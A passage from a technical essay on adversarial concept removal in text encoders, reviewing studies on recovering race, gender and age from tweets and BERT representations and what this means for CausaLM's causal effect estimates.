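| Two adversaries | 57.4 | 56.4 | 58.8 |
| Five adversaries | 54.8 | 54.1 | 55.7 |

Using five adversaries improved removal for every attribute, but the probe still did better than chance. The other changes helped in some cases and hurt in others. With 8,000 units, the probe's accuracy fell by 3 points for gender but rose slightly above its level without an adversary for age. Some of these differences may be noise, since retraining could easily shift a result by a point or more.

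In the unbalanced data, larger adversaries raised the probe's accuracy for race from 60.6 per cent to between 63.8 and 69.4 per cent. Training with two adversaries raised it to 70.8 per cent, while training with five lowered it to 58.6 per cent. Elazar and Goldberg also tried restarting the adversary at intervals, training it alone for some epochs before it could influence the encoder, and giving it more layers. None of these worked better than the changes in the table.

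Stronger adversaries also made training unstable. At $\lambda = 5$, the sentiment classifier never did better than chance. With five adversaries, it stayed at chance for five epochs before it began to learn, and with ten it learned nothing. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018) reports similar trouble and calls adversarial training "hard to get right and often touchy" because poor settings quickly make it diverge.

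Part of the trouble with ensembles may be that Elazar and Goldberg summed the adversaries' losses, so ten adversaries sent the encoder roughly ten times as much reversed gradient as one. Later researchers averaged the losses instead, which keeps the total weight the same, and could train with up to 20 adversaries.

### Where the remaining information was

To find out which part of the encoder leaked information about race, Elazar and Goldberg combined parts of two encoders, one trained without an adversary and one trained against five. Each encoder has a table of word vectors and a recurrent network that reads those vectors in order. The figures are the fresh probe's accuracy at predicting race.

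| | Word vectors trained without an adversary | Word vectors trained against five |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network trained without an adversary | 64.5 | 67.8 |
| Recurrent network trained against five | 59.3 | 54.8 |

Replacing the recurrent network affected leakage much more than replacing the word vectors did, so most of the leakage came from how the encoder combined words. Sentiment classifiers using either mixed encoder were still more than 60 per cent accurate, which suggests that the parts worked together reasonably well.

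The word vectors did contribute, and rare words may be one reason. Training adjusts a word's vector only when the word occurs, so adversarial training has few chances to remove dialect information from the vector of an unusual spelling. To test this, Elazar and Goldberg repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. For 946 tweets, at least nine of the ten probes predicted the same race for the author, and that prediction was correct for 776 of the tweets. Words found only in these 946 tweets were significantly rarer than words found only in tweets where the probes split evenly. Examples from the correctly classified tweets include "Naw", "Bestfrand" and "Going over Bae house".

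Another possible explanation was that the encoder had overfitted, removing race or gender from its representations of the training tweets but not of other tweets. To test this, Elazar and Goldberg trained probes on 90 per cent of the training tweets and tested them on the remaining 10 per cent. If overfitting were the cause, accuracy on these tweets should have been close to 50 per cent, but it ranged from 58.1 per cent for gender to 64.3 per cent for race in the mention task. Race and gender could therefore still be recovered even from tweets used in adversarial training.

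### How an adversary at chance can miss information

The adversary learns from an encoder that changes at every step, whereas a fresh probe can take as long as it needs with a fixed one. A small example shows why this matters. Suppose the encoder reduces each tweet to a single number, $+a$ for one group of authors and $-a$ for the other. The adversary multiplies this number by a weight $w$ and guesses the group from the sign of the result. Its loss is $\log(1+e^{-wa})$. With gradient reversal at $\lambda = 1$ and very small training steps, the two values change at the rates

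$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{a}{1+e^{wa}}, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = -\frac{w}{1+e^{wa}}$$

It follows that

$$\frac{d}{dt}(a^2+w^2) = 2a\frac{da}{dt} + 2w\frac{dw}{dt} = 0$$

The point $(a, w)$ therefore moves around a circle and never settles at zero. If training starts at $a=1$ and $w=0$, the adversary's weight grows while $a$ shrinks. When $a$ reaches zero, the encoder's output carries no information about the group, but $w$ is now 1 and keeps pushing $a$ down. The signs of the two groups then swap, so the adversary is wrong about every tweet. By the time the adversary has reduced $w$ to zero, $a$ is −1. The adversary's loss is then $\log 2$, the same as for random guessing, but a fresh probe with a negative weight would classify every tweet correctly. With steps of ordinary size, the circle slowly widens.

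*Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* reports the same circling in a similar model with one weight each for the encoder, the adversary and the task classifier. The circling occurred when the task classifier's weight was fixed at zero, but training converged from some other starting points. Real encoders have many more weights, and the probes on tweets were far from perfect, so circling can't fully explain why a removed attribute can be recovered. But it does show that an adversary can perform at chance no matter how much information remains.

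Klein and Nabi (2025), in *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training*, say a removed attribute can still be recovered because the adversary and the main-task classifier learn at different speeds. But speed alone doesn't explain a result from Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*. In natural language inference, a classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. People who write contradictions often use words like "no" and "never", so a classifier can guess the answer from the second sentence alone with 67 per cent accuracy, about twice the rate of always choosing the most common label. Stacey and colleagues used adversaries to remove these clues from an LSTM encoder's vectors.

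During this training, they also trained an independent classifier that had no influence on the encoder. Like the adversary, it had to adapt as the encoder changed, but it still reached 58 per cent. Probes trained after they froze the encoder reached 62 per cent. Most of the clues were therefore already readable while the encoder was changing, and the encoder had learned to defeat one particular adversary.

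#### Wrong predictions also carry information

The encoder is trained to make the adversary wrong rather than uncertain. Consistently wrong guesses between two groups are as informative as correct ones, so Elazar and Goldberg also counted probe accuracies below 50 per cent as leakage. With more groups, the attribute can leak even when the adversary makes no confident mistakes. *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* gives an example with three categories, the first of which is correct. An adversary that assigns them probabilities of 0.33, 0.17 and 0.50 has the same loss as one that assigns 0.33 to each, but its output distinguishes the second category from the third.

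The paper solves this by training the encoder to make the adversary's probabilities equal. Instead of maximising the adversary's loss, the encoder minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,U)$, where $q$ is the adversary's probabilities and $U$ is the uniform distribution. In the example with one number per tweet, this always pushes $a$ towards zero and stops there, so the circling ends.

In a test on photographs of faces lit from five directions, this change reduced a newly trained classifier's accuracy in identifying the direction from 57 to 40 per cent, still about twice the rate of guessing. The gains vary widely between data sets. Klein and Nabi compiled earlier results for a set of images in 100 classes, where the encoder should keep only the broader group each class belongs to. Accuracy for the exact class was 80 per cent after training that maximised the adversary's loss and 16 per cent after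 training for equal probabilities. Each group contains five classes, so guessing from the group alone would be right 20 per cent of the time. For a data set about bank customers, they list 80 per cent for both methods, but the original paper reported a drop from 80.2 to 72.7 per cent.

#### The adversary's design limits what it can find

An adversary can only push the encoder to remove information that the adversary itself can use. Suppose a vector contains two numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and the author is a woman exactly when the two are equal. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted numbers and compares the total with a threshold, can get at most three of the four combinations right. If it is trained with the usual loss, it does no better than chance, because the loss is lowest when it gives every author a probability of 0.5. A probe with a hidden layer can learn to classify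 all four combinations correctly.

Stacey and colleagues found a similar pattern in their inference data. They trained encoders against adversaries that were either linear or had hidden layers, then tested the encoders with both kinds of probe.

| Encoder vector | Adversaries | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 numbers | 5 linear | 44% | 66% |
| 512 numbers | 5 non-linear | 55% | 60% |
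| 2,048 numbers | 10 linear | 56% | 66% |
| 2,048 numbers | 10 non-linear | 61% | 62% |

After training against linear adversaries, the non-linear probe reached 66 per cent, about the same as a linear probe on an encoder trained without adversaries. Training against non-linear adversaries instead left less information that the non-linear probe could recover, but more that the linear probe could. Stacey and colleagues suggest that a larger number of non-linear adversaries may be needed.

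*FairSplit* (2026) shows the same gap between probes. It divides representations of images and tabular data into one part that should contain a sensitive attribute and another that should not. On one data set, a linear probe did no better than chance at predicting the attribute from the second part, but a probe with two hidden layers recovered it in every setting. On the tweets, the adversary and the probe had the same design, so a design mismatch can't explain the difference between 49 and 56 per cent.

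### Do the probes work on new authors?

Yanai Elazar also co-wrote a critical reply, *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), which examined what the probes had learned. A clue to an author's gender may hold in most texts, only in texts of a certain kind, or by accident in one collection. A probe can find many accidental correlations in a vector of 300 numbers, and these would not bias decisions about people outside that collection.

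Barrett and colleagues repeated the mention experiments for gender and age. They set aside 10,000 tweets by authors who did not appear in the training data, then tested the same probes on other collections. The table gives the accuracies in per cent.

| Test texts | Gender, no adversary | Gender, after adversarial training | Age, no adversary | Age, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
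| Original tweet collection | 56.8 | 53.7 | 67.9 | 53.5 |
| Tweets by 100 new authors | 50.9 | 52.6 | | |
| Another collection of tweets | 51.6 | 50.7 | | |
| Blogs | 50.9 | 50.0 | 50.6 | 55.1 |
| Hotel reviews | 50.4 | 49.3 | 51.0 | 50.3 |
| Other social media | 50.3 | 48.3 | 50.3 | 50.2 |

Outside the original collection, most results were close to 50 per cent. This was true even without an adversary, so the original encoders may have contained little general information about gender or age. In a small test, 28 people read the tweets that the probes had classified most confidently and couldn't reliably tell which were written by men and which by women.

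Two results don't fit this account well. After adversarial training, the age probe did better on blogs (55.1 per cent) than on tweets from the original collection, and the gender probe reached 52.6 per cent on tweets by 100 new authors. The paper does not mark the gender result as significant. If the 49,600 tweets were independent, chance would rarely move a guessing probe's score by more than half a point. But each author wrote about 500 of them, so they are not fully independent, and the evidence is weaker than the number of tweets suggests.

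The reply did not include a test on race, the attribute for which the original experiment had a result on 166,000 unseen tweets. Clues to race are also the most likely to hold for new authors, because the race labels depend partly on the words in the tweets. However, the unseen tweets came from the same collection, and Elazar and Goldberg do not state whether they retrained the probe on them. If they did, the 59.7 per cent result shows that race can be recovered from the encoder's output for new tweets, but not that the old probe would have recovered it.

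The reply therefore weakens the claim that the gender and age results reveal a general bias. It does not show that adversarial training removes attributes completely, and Barrett and colleagues call their findings "orthogonal" to the original conclusion that such training sometimes fails. Even correlations that hold only within one data set are a problem for effect estimation, because Feder and colleagues train their classifiers and calculate TReATE on sentences from the same data set. A classifier can therefore use a trace of gender that would be useless on other data.

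### Ensembles of adversaries

Stacey and colleagues tested whether more adversaries remove more information, and whether this depends on the size of the encoder's vector. For each encoder, they trained 20 linear probes and reported the best one. An accuracy of about 34 per cent would mean the clues had been removed.

| Adversaries | Vector of 256 numbers | Vector of 512 | Vector of 1,024 | Vector of 2,048 |
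|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 65% | 66% | 66% |
| One | 44% | 52% | 58% | 62% |
| Five | 42% | 45% | 53% | 58% |
| Ten | 43% | 44% | 52% | 57% |
| Twenty | 44% | 44% | 52% | 53% |

A single adversary worked much less well on large vectors, presumably because they have more places to store the same clue. Using several adversaries helped, but going beyond five made little or no difference except on the largest vectors. With one adversary, a very large $\lambda$ also removed more of the clues, but accuracy on the main task collapsed, whereas with 20 adversaries it did not collapse even at the largest values of $\lambda$.

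If the members of an ensemble all learn to read the same clues, extra ones add little. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, therefore penalised adversaries for resembling each other. With $H_i$ for the table of hidden-layer outputs that adversary $i$ produces on a batch of tweets, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}} = \lambda_{\text{diff}}\sum_{i \neq j}\left\|H_i^{\top}H_j\right\|_F^2$$

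The expression inside the bars compares every hidden unit of one adversary with every hidden unit of another. The sum of squares is zero when no unit of one overlaps with any unit of the other, in which case each adversary has to detect race in a different way.

Han and colleagues used tweets from the same source, with race and sentiment correlated in the training data. They placed two trainable layers on top of a fixed encoder. The table shows averages over ten runs. The bias gap is the difference, in percentage points, between how often the classifier recognises a positive case in each of the two groups.

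| Training | Bias gap | Race from the hidden layer | Race from the classifier's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 31.8 | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| One adversary | 13.0 | 84.3% | 61.5% |
| Three adversaries | 12.0 | 85.3% | 63.2% |
| Three adversaries that must differ | 8.4 | 84.5% | 61.1% |

Forcing the adversaries to differ reduced the bias gap and made it vary less between runs. But a linear probe could still predict race from the hidden layer almost as well as it could without an adversary. A classifier can apparently become much fairer while its representation retains nearly all the information about race, as long as its final layer makes little use of it. Han and colleagues say the leakage is partly due to the fixed encoder, and conclude that adversarial training can't remove an attribute unless it also changes the pre-trained encoder.

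### Recovery tests on transformer encoders

Transformers such as BERT have largely replaced LSTMs as text encoders, but more recent tests show that removed attributes can still be recovered from them. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) compared their removal method with five older ones on BERT, using tweets labelled for race and online biographies labelled for gender. One of the older methods, Adversarial Scrubbing, fine-tunes the encoder against an adversary, as CausaLM does, but also trains it on the main task. For each encoder, they trained several kinds of non-linear probe and reported the accuracy of the best one.

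On BERT encoders fine-tuned with even the best of the older methods, the probe still predicted race 12 points above chance in the mention task and 13 points above chance in the sentiment task, and it predicted gender 14 points above chance in the biographies. These margins are at least twice the 6 points that Elazar and Goldberg found for race in the sentiment task, though the two studies used different encoders, probes and training data.

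Complete removal does seem possible on such data. Akbari and colleagues' new method directly minimises a measure of statistical dependence instead of training a classifier as an adversary, and it brought their probes close to chance on all three tasks. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) used the same type of method in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* and reduced the prediction of gender from BERT's vectors to roughly chance. They write that adversarial training alone can't guarantee removal because later classifiers can recover the attribute.

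Gradient reversal can work better under other conditions. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), it brought a linear probe on a model for tabular data close to guessing, with an AUC of 0.542 at $\lambda = 25$. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random member of one group higher than a random member of the other, so 0.5 means guessing. On the tweets, training had already failed at $\lambda = 5$. A non-linear probe might still recover information from the tabular model that the linear probe missed.

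### What carries over to CausaLM

CausaLM's adversarial training changes all of BERT's layers, which avoids one of the weaknesses in these experiments. But it uses a single adversary per concept, with $\lambda = 1$, as in the standard set-up that left race recoverable from tweets. Stacey and colleagues tested vectors of 512 and 1,024 numbers, somewhat smaller and somewhat larger than BERT's, and found that one adversary removed only some of the clues and that five did clearly better. Their encoder was an LSTM, so the results may not apply to BERT, but they are a reason to try several adversaries with CausaLM.

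Running the adversary before the task training gives leftover information another way to affect the predictions. Elazar and Goldberg trained the sentiment classifier and the encoder together while the adversary was still active. In CausaLM, the emotion classifier is trained from scratch after the adversary is removed, like a fresh probe that predicts emotion instead of gender. If gender is correlated with emotion in the training data, the classifier can reduce its training loss by using any traces of gender the adversary missed. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved for simplified models that a classifier can still use the concept even when trained alongside an adversary that performs at chance.

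Feder and colleagues checked their encoder with separately trained probes instead of trusting the adversary's score, which is the most important recommendation from the tweet experiments. Their gender probes scored only slightly above chance. This is plausible because their sentences express gender in far fewer ways than tweets do. Each of the 20 names occurs in about 1,700 sentences, so the adversary had many opportunities to remove them. The adversary may miss more in reviews, which contain many rare adjectives and topic words.

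A probe tested on the same 20 names used in adversarial training can't show whether the encoder would also hide the gender of names it never saw, so that would need a test on new names. For the estimates on the original sentences, a more useful check would be to train several non-linear probes on BERT-CF and report the best result for each version of the data separately.

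## When the concept to forget is correlated with the concepts to keep

Even with a perfect adversary, two concepts can be so closely correlated that an encoder that keeps one still reveals the other. Feder and colleagues describe a doctor with a wordy style who sees more patients with severe depression than other doctors do, so a classifier may learn to treat wordiness as a sign of depression. To measure the effect of style, an analyst would make style the treated concept and diagnosis a control concept. Suppose the data consist of 1,000 notes in which style and diagnosis agree 90 per cent of the time.

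| | Depressed | Not depressed |
|---|---|---|
| Wordy note | 450 | 50 |
| Plain note | 50 | 450 |

If an encoder drops every trace of style but keeps the diagnosis perfectly, a newly trained probe can still guess "wordy" for each depressed patient and "plain" for everyone else, which is right for 900 notes. The encoder has then done exactly what the analyst wanted, even though the probe's 90 per cent accuracy looks like a failure.

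Lowering the accuracy of style predictions to 50 per cent would also make the diagnosis harder to predict from the vector. The style and diagnosis labels differ in only a tenth of the notes, so a classifier that predicts the diagnosis with accuracy $a$ also predicts style with accuracy of at least $a - 0.1$. If no classifier can predict style with more than 50 per cent accuracy, none can predict the diagnosis with more than 60 per cent accuracy.

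An encoder can reach that limit only by using the style. Suppose it stores a single mark, "depressed" or "not depressed", which is correct in all 100 notes where style and diagnosis differ, but in only 500 of the 900 where they agree. The mark then matches the diagnosis in 600 of the 1,000 notes and the style in 500, so a probe for style does no better than chance. But for a depressed patient, the mark is always correct if the note is plain and correct only 56 per cent of the time if it is wordy, so rewriting the note in another style would change the representation.

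### How the weight of forgetting decides the conflict

The strength of the adversary determines which of these encoders training favours. If every head is ideal and we ignore BERT's two language exercises, CausaLM's encoder minimises $H(K \mid h) - \lambda H(C \mid h)$. Here $K$ is the diagnosis, $C$ is the style, $h$ is the vector, and each $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about a concept once the vector is known. The table gives the value of this expression for three encoders, where lower is better.

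| Encoder | Uncertainty about diagnosis | Uncertainty about style | Objective, λ = 1 | Objective, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps only the diagnosis | 0 | 0.325 | −0.325 | −0.650 |
| Stores the unreliable mark | 0.673 | 0.693 | −0.020 | −0.713 |
| Keeps nothing | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |

At $\lambda = 1$, the value CausaLM uses, no encoder can beat the one that keeps only the diagnosis. The rules for combining uncertainties give

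$$H(K \mid h) - H(C \mid h) = H(K \mid C, h) - H(C \mid K, h) \geq -H(C \mid K) = -0.325$$

At $\lambda = 2$, the encoder with the unreliable mark and even an encoder that keeps nothing score better than the one the analyst wants. Raising $\lambda$ is a natural response when a probe still finds the treated concept, but when the concepts are correlated, it can destroy the control concept and make the representation depend on the treated one in a new way. In practice, BERT's language tasks also reward the encoder for keeping the diagnosis, so the switch would probably happen at a higher $\lambda$ than in this example.

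### Three meanings of forgetting

The example separates three conditions people may mean when they say an encoder has forgotten a concept. In the formulas, $\phi$ is the encoder, $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of", and $X(c)$ is the text as it would have been if the concept had value $c$.

| Condition | Formula | Keeps only the diagnosis | Stores the unreliable mark |
|---|---|---|---|
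| Independence | $\phi(X) \perp C$ | No | Yes |
| Independence given the controls | $\phi(X) \perp C \mid K$ | Yes | No |
| Invariance | $\phi(X(c)) = \phi(X(c'))$ for every text | Yes | No |

CausaLM defines its goal as invariance, meaning that two texts that differ only in the treated concept should receive the same representation. But its adversarial training pushes the representation to be independent of the treated concept. The adversary receives only the encoder's vector, so its loss is highest when the vector gives no information about the treated concept, including information that comes through the controls. The control heads oppose this by training the encoder to keep information about the controls, but the loss doesn't distinguish clues that come through the controls from other clues about the treated concept.

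In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch and colleagues (2021) worked out when invariance implies one of the two kinds of independence. They studied predictors that should not respond to an irrelevant part of the input, such as a sentiment classifier that should ignore the gender of a sentence's subject. An invariant predictor can use only the parts of the text the concept does not affect. Whether its output is independent of the concept therefore depends on how those parts are related to the concept in the data, which depends on the causal structure.

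When the label affects the text, as when a reviewer's opinion of a product determines the words of the review, the output of an invariant predictor is independent of the concept among texts with the same label, but usually not across all texts. When the text affects the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, the result depends on why the concept and the label are associated. If they have a common cause, invariance implies independence across all texts. If the association comes from how the examples were selected, invariance implies independence among texts with the same label, provided that the parts of the text affected by the concept add no information about the label once the concept and the rest of the text are known.

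If we treat the diagnosis as the label, the clinical notes have the first structure, since the patient's condition affects what the doctor writes. An encoder that ignores style should therefore produce vectors that are independent of style among depressed patients and, separately, among other patients. Requiring independence across all 1,000 notes would rule out the encoder the analyst wants.

Independence of either kind does not prove invariance. Suppose that gender is unrelated to everything else in the sentences about Sara and Dan, and that half of the sentences mention a place. An encoder could store +1 for women and −1 for men when the sentence mentions a place, and the reverse when it doesn't. If the vector contains nothing else about places, a probe can't predict gender from it at all, even among sentences with the same emotion. Yet changing Sara to Dan always flips the number's sign.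 Veitch and colleagues therefore treat independence as a necessary condition for invariance, not as its definition.

### Why a probe uses correlated features

Kumar and colleagues proved that a probe may use features correlated with the concept even when they add no accuracy. A common explanation for misleading probes, that they use correlated features to gain accuracy when the concept's own features are weak, therefore doesn't cover every case.

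Their lemma assumes conditions that should favour a probe that uses only the concept's features. The encoder is frozen and its features are disentangled, so some numbers in the vector depend only on the concept and the others only on the main task. A linear classifier can predict the concept perfectly from the concept features alone. The probe is also linear, and training chooses the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest examples. Ordinary logistic regression approaches the same boundary if the classes are separable and training continues long enough.

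Kumar and colleagues illustrate the geometry with biographies of surgeons and nurses, each reduced to one number for gender and one for profession.

| Biography | Gender feature | Profession feature | Distance from boundary, gender only | Distance from boundary, both features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male surgeon (common) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Female nurse (common) | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Male nurse (rare) | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
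| Female surgeon (rare) | −3 | 1 | 3 | 1.41 |

A probe that uses only the sign of the gender feature classifies every biography correctly, and the nearest biographies are at a distance of 1 from its decision boundary. A probe that weights gender and profession equally is also always correct, but the nearest biographies are 1.41 from its boundary. Maximum-margin training therefore produces the second probe, even though using profession doesn't make it more accurate.

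The lemma requires only that the profession feature separate the genders among the biographies closest to the clean probe's boundary. A data set can meet this condition even if profession predicts gender poorly overall. When the concept has a single feature, the condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

An adversary that learns this way penalises the encoder for information about profession as well as gender. Similarly, classifiers for the main task will use a correlated concept even when the task's own features are enough.

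### Two encoders with the same probe accuracy

In the theorem on adversarial training, a trainable linear layer follows the frozen, disentangled features. A linear task classifier and a linear adversary both take this layer's output as input. In the proof, the task classifier uses only one direction of that output, so Kumar and colleagues reduce the output to a single number that both share.

Suppose the task is now to predict the profession, and the rare biographies have the clearest profession feature. A clean layer passes on only this feature, while a mixed layer adds the gender feature and divides the sum by $\sqrt{2}$.

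| Biography | Profession feature | Gender feature | Clean number | Mixed number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male surgeon (common) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Female surgeon (rare) | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Female nurse (common) | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.41 |
| Male nurse (rare) | −3 | 1 | −3 | −1.41 |

Both layers give surgeons a positive number and nurses a negative one, so an adversary that predicts gender from the sign makes the same predictions with either layer. If 90 per cent of the biographies are of the common types, it is right 90 per cent of the time. The mixed layer has the larger margin for profession, so it scores better on the task classifier's objective. But changing the male surgeon's gender to female, with the profession feature unchanged, moves the mixed layer's output from 1.41 to 0, the boundary between surgeon and nurse, while the clean layer's output stays at 1.

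In the first part of the theorem, Kumar and colleagues show that there is always a layer that depends on the concept, has the same adversary accuracy as the clean layer and gives the main task a larger margin. The second part covers the combined objective, where the encoder also gains from a higher adversary loss, and it requires two more assumptions. First, the task and concept labels must agree among the examples nearest to the clean task classifier's boundary. Second, the concept's features must indicate the task label in those examples more strongly than they indicate the concept label in the adversary's hardest examples, after scaling by the adversary's weight. Mixing in a small enough amount of the concept then improves the combined objective, so training that starts at the clean solution will move away from it.

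The theorem and the calculation for the clinical notes, where the clean encoder was the best possible at $\lambda = 1$, reach different conclusions because they assume different heads. The calculation assumes an ideal head, which gains nothing from the style if it can already predict the diagnosis with certainty. The theorem assumes a maximum-margin head, which gains whenever its nearest examples move farther from the boundary, even if it already classifies all of them correctly. Real classifier heads fall somewhere between the two, since they are not ideal and usually keep reducing their loss by becoming more confident after their predictions are correct.

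The theorem also doesn't show how well a stronger probe would do. In the table, a probe that used both the size and the sign of the clean number could identify the rare biographies and so recover everyone's gender. The proof covers a system with one shared number and a linear adversary, which is much simpler than BERT.

### Testing removal on sentence pairs, tweets and synthetic text

Kumar and colleagues dropped these assumptions in their experiments. For the real texts they used RoBERTa and fine-tuned the whole encoder.

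| Data | Main task | Concept to remove |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs | Does the second sentence contradict the first? | Negation words such as "nobody" and "never" in the second sentence |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does the tweet mention another user? | The author's gender |
| Twitter-AAE | Is the tweet positive or negative? | The author's race |
| Synthetic text | Does the sentence contain a number word? | Sentence length |

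The two sets of tweets come from the collections that Elazar and Goldberg used. From each real collection, Kumar and colleagues drew 10,000 examples and made several versions with different correlations. They measured the correlation as the share of examples in which the two labels agree, from 0.5 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). They trained the adversarial models for 20 epochs and chose the adversary's weight that removed the concept most effectively.

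Because probe accuracy can't show whether a classifier uses a concept, they introduced a spuriousness score. It looks at the minority group, the examples in which the usual correlation fails, such as contradictions without a negation word. A classifier that relies on the correlation will do badly there. With $f$ for the classifier being tested, $f^*$ for a clean one and $S_{min}$ for the minority group, the score is

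$$\psi(f) = \left|\,1 - \frac{\text{Acc}_f(S_{min})}{\text{Acc}_{f^*}(S_{min})}\,\right|$$

If the clean classifier is right for 80 per cent of the minority group and the tested classifier for 60 per cent, the score is 0.25. Kumar and colleagues obtain the clean classifier by training only on examples with the same value of the concept, so the concept can't help predict the label.

On MultiNLI, adversarial training gave a lower score than ordinary training, but the score remained well above zero at every level of correlation. The probe's accuracy levelled off above 50 per cent, at a value that rose with the correlation between the labels, as we would expect if the encoder kept the features for contradiction. The same plateau would appear if it had also kept some features for negation, so the analyst couldn't tell from the probe which had happened.

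Adversarial training did not significantly reduce the score on either set of tweets. The result was worse on the synthetic text, where the score was zero after ordinary training but above zero after adversarial training. In another experiment on MultiNLI, Kumar and colleagues started with a classifier that did not use negation words. Its score was low at first and rose once adversarial training began. They propose this experiment as a general test, because a removal method should leave a classifier alone if it does not use the concept.

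The spuriousness score can rise even when a classifier doesn't use the concept, because accuracy on the minority group also falls when training damages the features for the main task. A classifier that guessed at random would be right half the time, and against a clean accuracy of 80 per cent it would score 0.375. Part of the rise for the clean classifier may therefore reflect general damage, which is a different failure from relying on the concept. Comparing accuracy on the majority group would help, because a classifier that relies on the concept should do well there.

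On the synthetic text, Kumar and colleagues could also change the concept directly and measure the change in the classifier's output, which is how the ground-truth effect is defined. This measure correlated with the spuriousness score at 0.83, so the score is a reasonable guide on that data.

These results also change how we should read earlier tests with newly trained probes. Elazar and Goldberg counted any probe accuracy above chance as leakage, but a probe can beat chance when labels are correlated, even if the encoder has lost the concept itself. This matters less for Elazar and Goldberg's main experiments, where race and sentiment were balanced.

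### How far the problem reaches in CausaLM

The theorem does not apply directly to CausaLM, because Kumar and colleagues studied an adversary and a task classifier that train together, while CausaLM trains its adversary before the task classifier is added. But the conflict in the clinical notes comes from the data, so it would exist whatever the order of training. If joyful sentences are mostly about women, an adversary for gender will penalise the encoder for keeping information about joy, whether or not an emotion classifier is attached.

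CausaLM's control head can also take the place of the task classifier in the theorem. It shares a vector with the adversary, and if the treated and control concepts are correlated, features of the treated concept can increase its margin. The proof does not carry over, because CausaLM trains all of BERT's layers and the vector has 768 dimensions, but training still rewards the control head for using features that increase its margin. The same is true of the emotion classifier that Feder and colleagues train later. By Kumar and colleagues' result for task classifiers, it may use leftover traces of gender even if the emotion words alone are enough to classify every training sentence correctly.

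How much of this occurred in the published experiments depends on how strongly the treated and control concepts were correlated. Feder and colleagues don't report those correlations, only the ones between treated concepts and labels. For gender and race, the correlation is probably close to zero. The corpus has ten male and ten female names, and ten of the twenty are European and ten African American. Each biased version uses names to link emotion to either gender or race, and nothing in that design connects gender with race. The control head therefore probably had no confounder to preserve in the experiments with the cleanest ground truth.

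Adjectives are more likely to conflict with their control concept. English adjectives often come before nouns, so the parts of speech of neighbouring words also help to show where an adjective belongs. Topics certainly conflict with their control concept. Feder and colleagues describe them as "confounders for one another by design", and chose the treated and control topics because both are typical of the same category of reviews. But there is no ground truth for topics, so we can't tell how the conflict affected the estimates. It is therefore largely untested whether CausaLM's estimates still agree closely with measured effects when a known confounder is strongly correlated with the treated concept, which is the situation that motivated the method.

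The aggressive version of the gender data has one strong correlation, between gender and emotion, since 90 per cent of the joyful sentences and 10 per cent of the others are about women. No head protects emotion, but the encoder clearly kept it, because the emotion classifier was still 97 per cent accurate on balanced data. A gender probe on the aggressive version should therefore be right almost 90 per cent of the time by guessing "woman" for joyful sentences and "man" for the rest, even if every direct trace of gender is gone.

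This may be consistent with the report by Feder and colleagues that their gender probes were only slightly more accurate than chance, depending on what they meant by "chance". Their figure is an average over three versions. About a quarter of the sentences are joyful, so always guessing the more common gender would be right about 60 per cent of the time on average, and guessing gender from emotion about 66 per cent. If they meant 60 per cent by chance, their result fits an encoder that has lost gender and kept emotion. If they meant 50 per cent, either the encoder had lost some information about joy or the probes failed to use it. Separate results for each version would settle the question.

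### Rebalancing the data

The simplest remedy is to remove the correlation from the adversary's training data. In the clinical example, the analyst could keep 50 notes from each of the four groups, discarding 800 of the 1,000 notes. If the encoder then retained only the diagnosis, the adversary would predict the style with 50 per cent accuracy, and forgetting the style would no longer conflict with keeping the diagnosis. Giving each of the 100 unusual notes a weight of nine keeps all the data, but by the usual formula for weighted samples, the set is then only as informative as about 360 equally weighted notes.

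In CausaLM, Feder and colleagues trained each counterfactual encoder on the same version of the data as its classifier. For gender and race, they could instead have trained one encoder per concept on sentences with random names and used it for all three versions of the data, with no downside. The encoder needs to learn only how the concept appears in text, not how it relates to emotion.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, show how much the evaluation of a removal method depends on the data. Their method, LEOPARD, looks for a projection that makes the vectors for one group statistically indistinguishable from those for another, and it pursues this independence without regard to any controls. One of their test sets contains 176,000 tweets balanced for both race and sentiment, so a method can remove race completely without losing any information about sentiment.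 They also use about 399,000 biographies from 28 occupations. Where an occupation has more men than women, making the vectors completely independent of gender requires losing some information about the occupation. They assume that the later task is unknown during removal, so they have no label to balance or condition on.

Even when labels are available, balancing only removes the correlation with concepts the analyst has labelled, and correlations with other concepts may remain. Ten binary control concepts give 1,024 combinations to balance, and many will have few texts or none. Balancing also doesn't ensure that the probe is clean, because the maximum-margin result depends on the examples near the boundary, not on the average correlation. In the example from the table of biographies, the probe would still use profession even if the data contained equal numbers of all four types.

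### Giving the adversary the control label

Another remedy is to tell the adversary what the encoder is allowed to keep. The adversary for style would receive the diagnosis as an extra input beside the vector. It could then guess the style with 90 per cent accuracy before looking at the vector, and would improve only if the vector contained something further about style. An ideal adversary of this kind has the loss $H(C \mid h, K)$, so the encoder's objective becomes

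$$\min_{\phi}\; H(K \mid h) - \lambda H(C \mid h, K)$$

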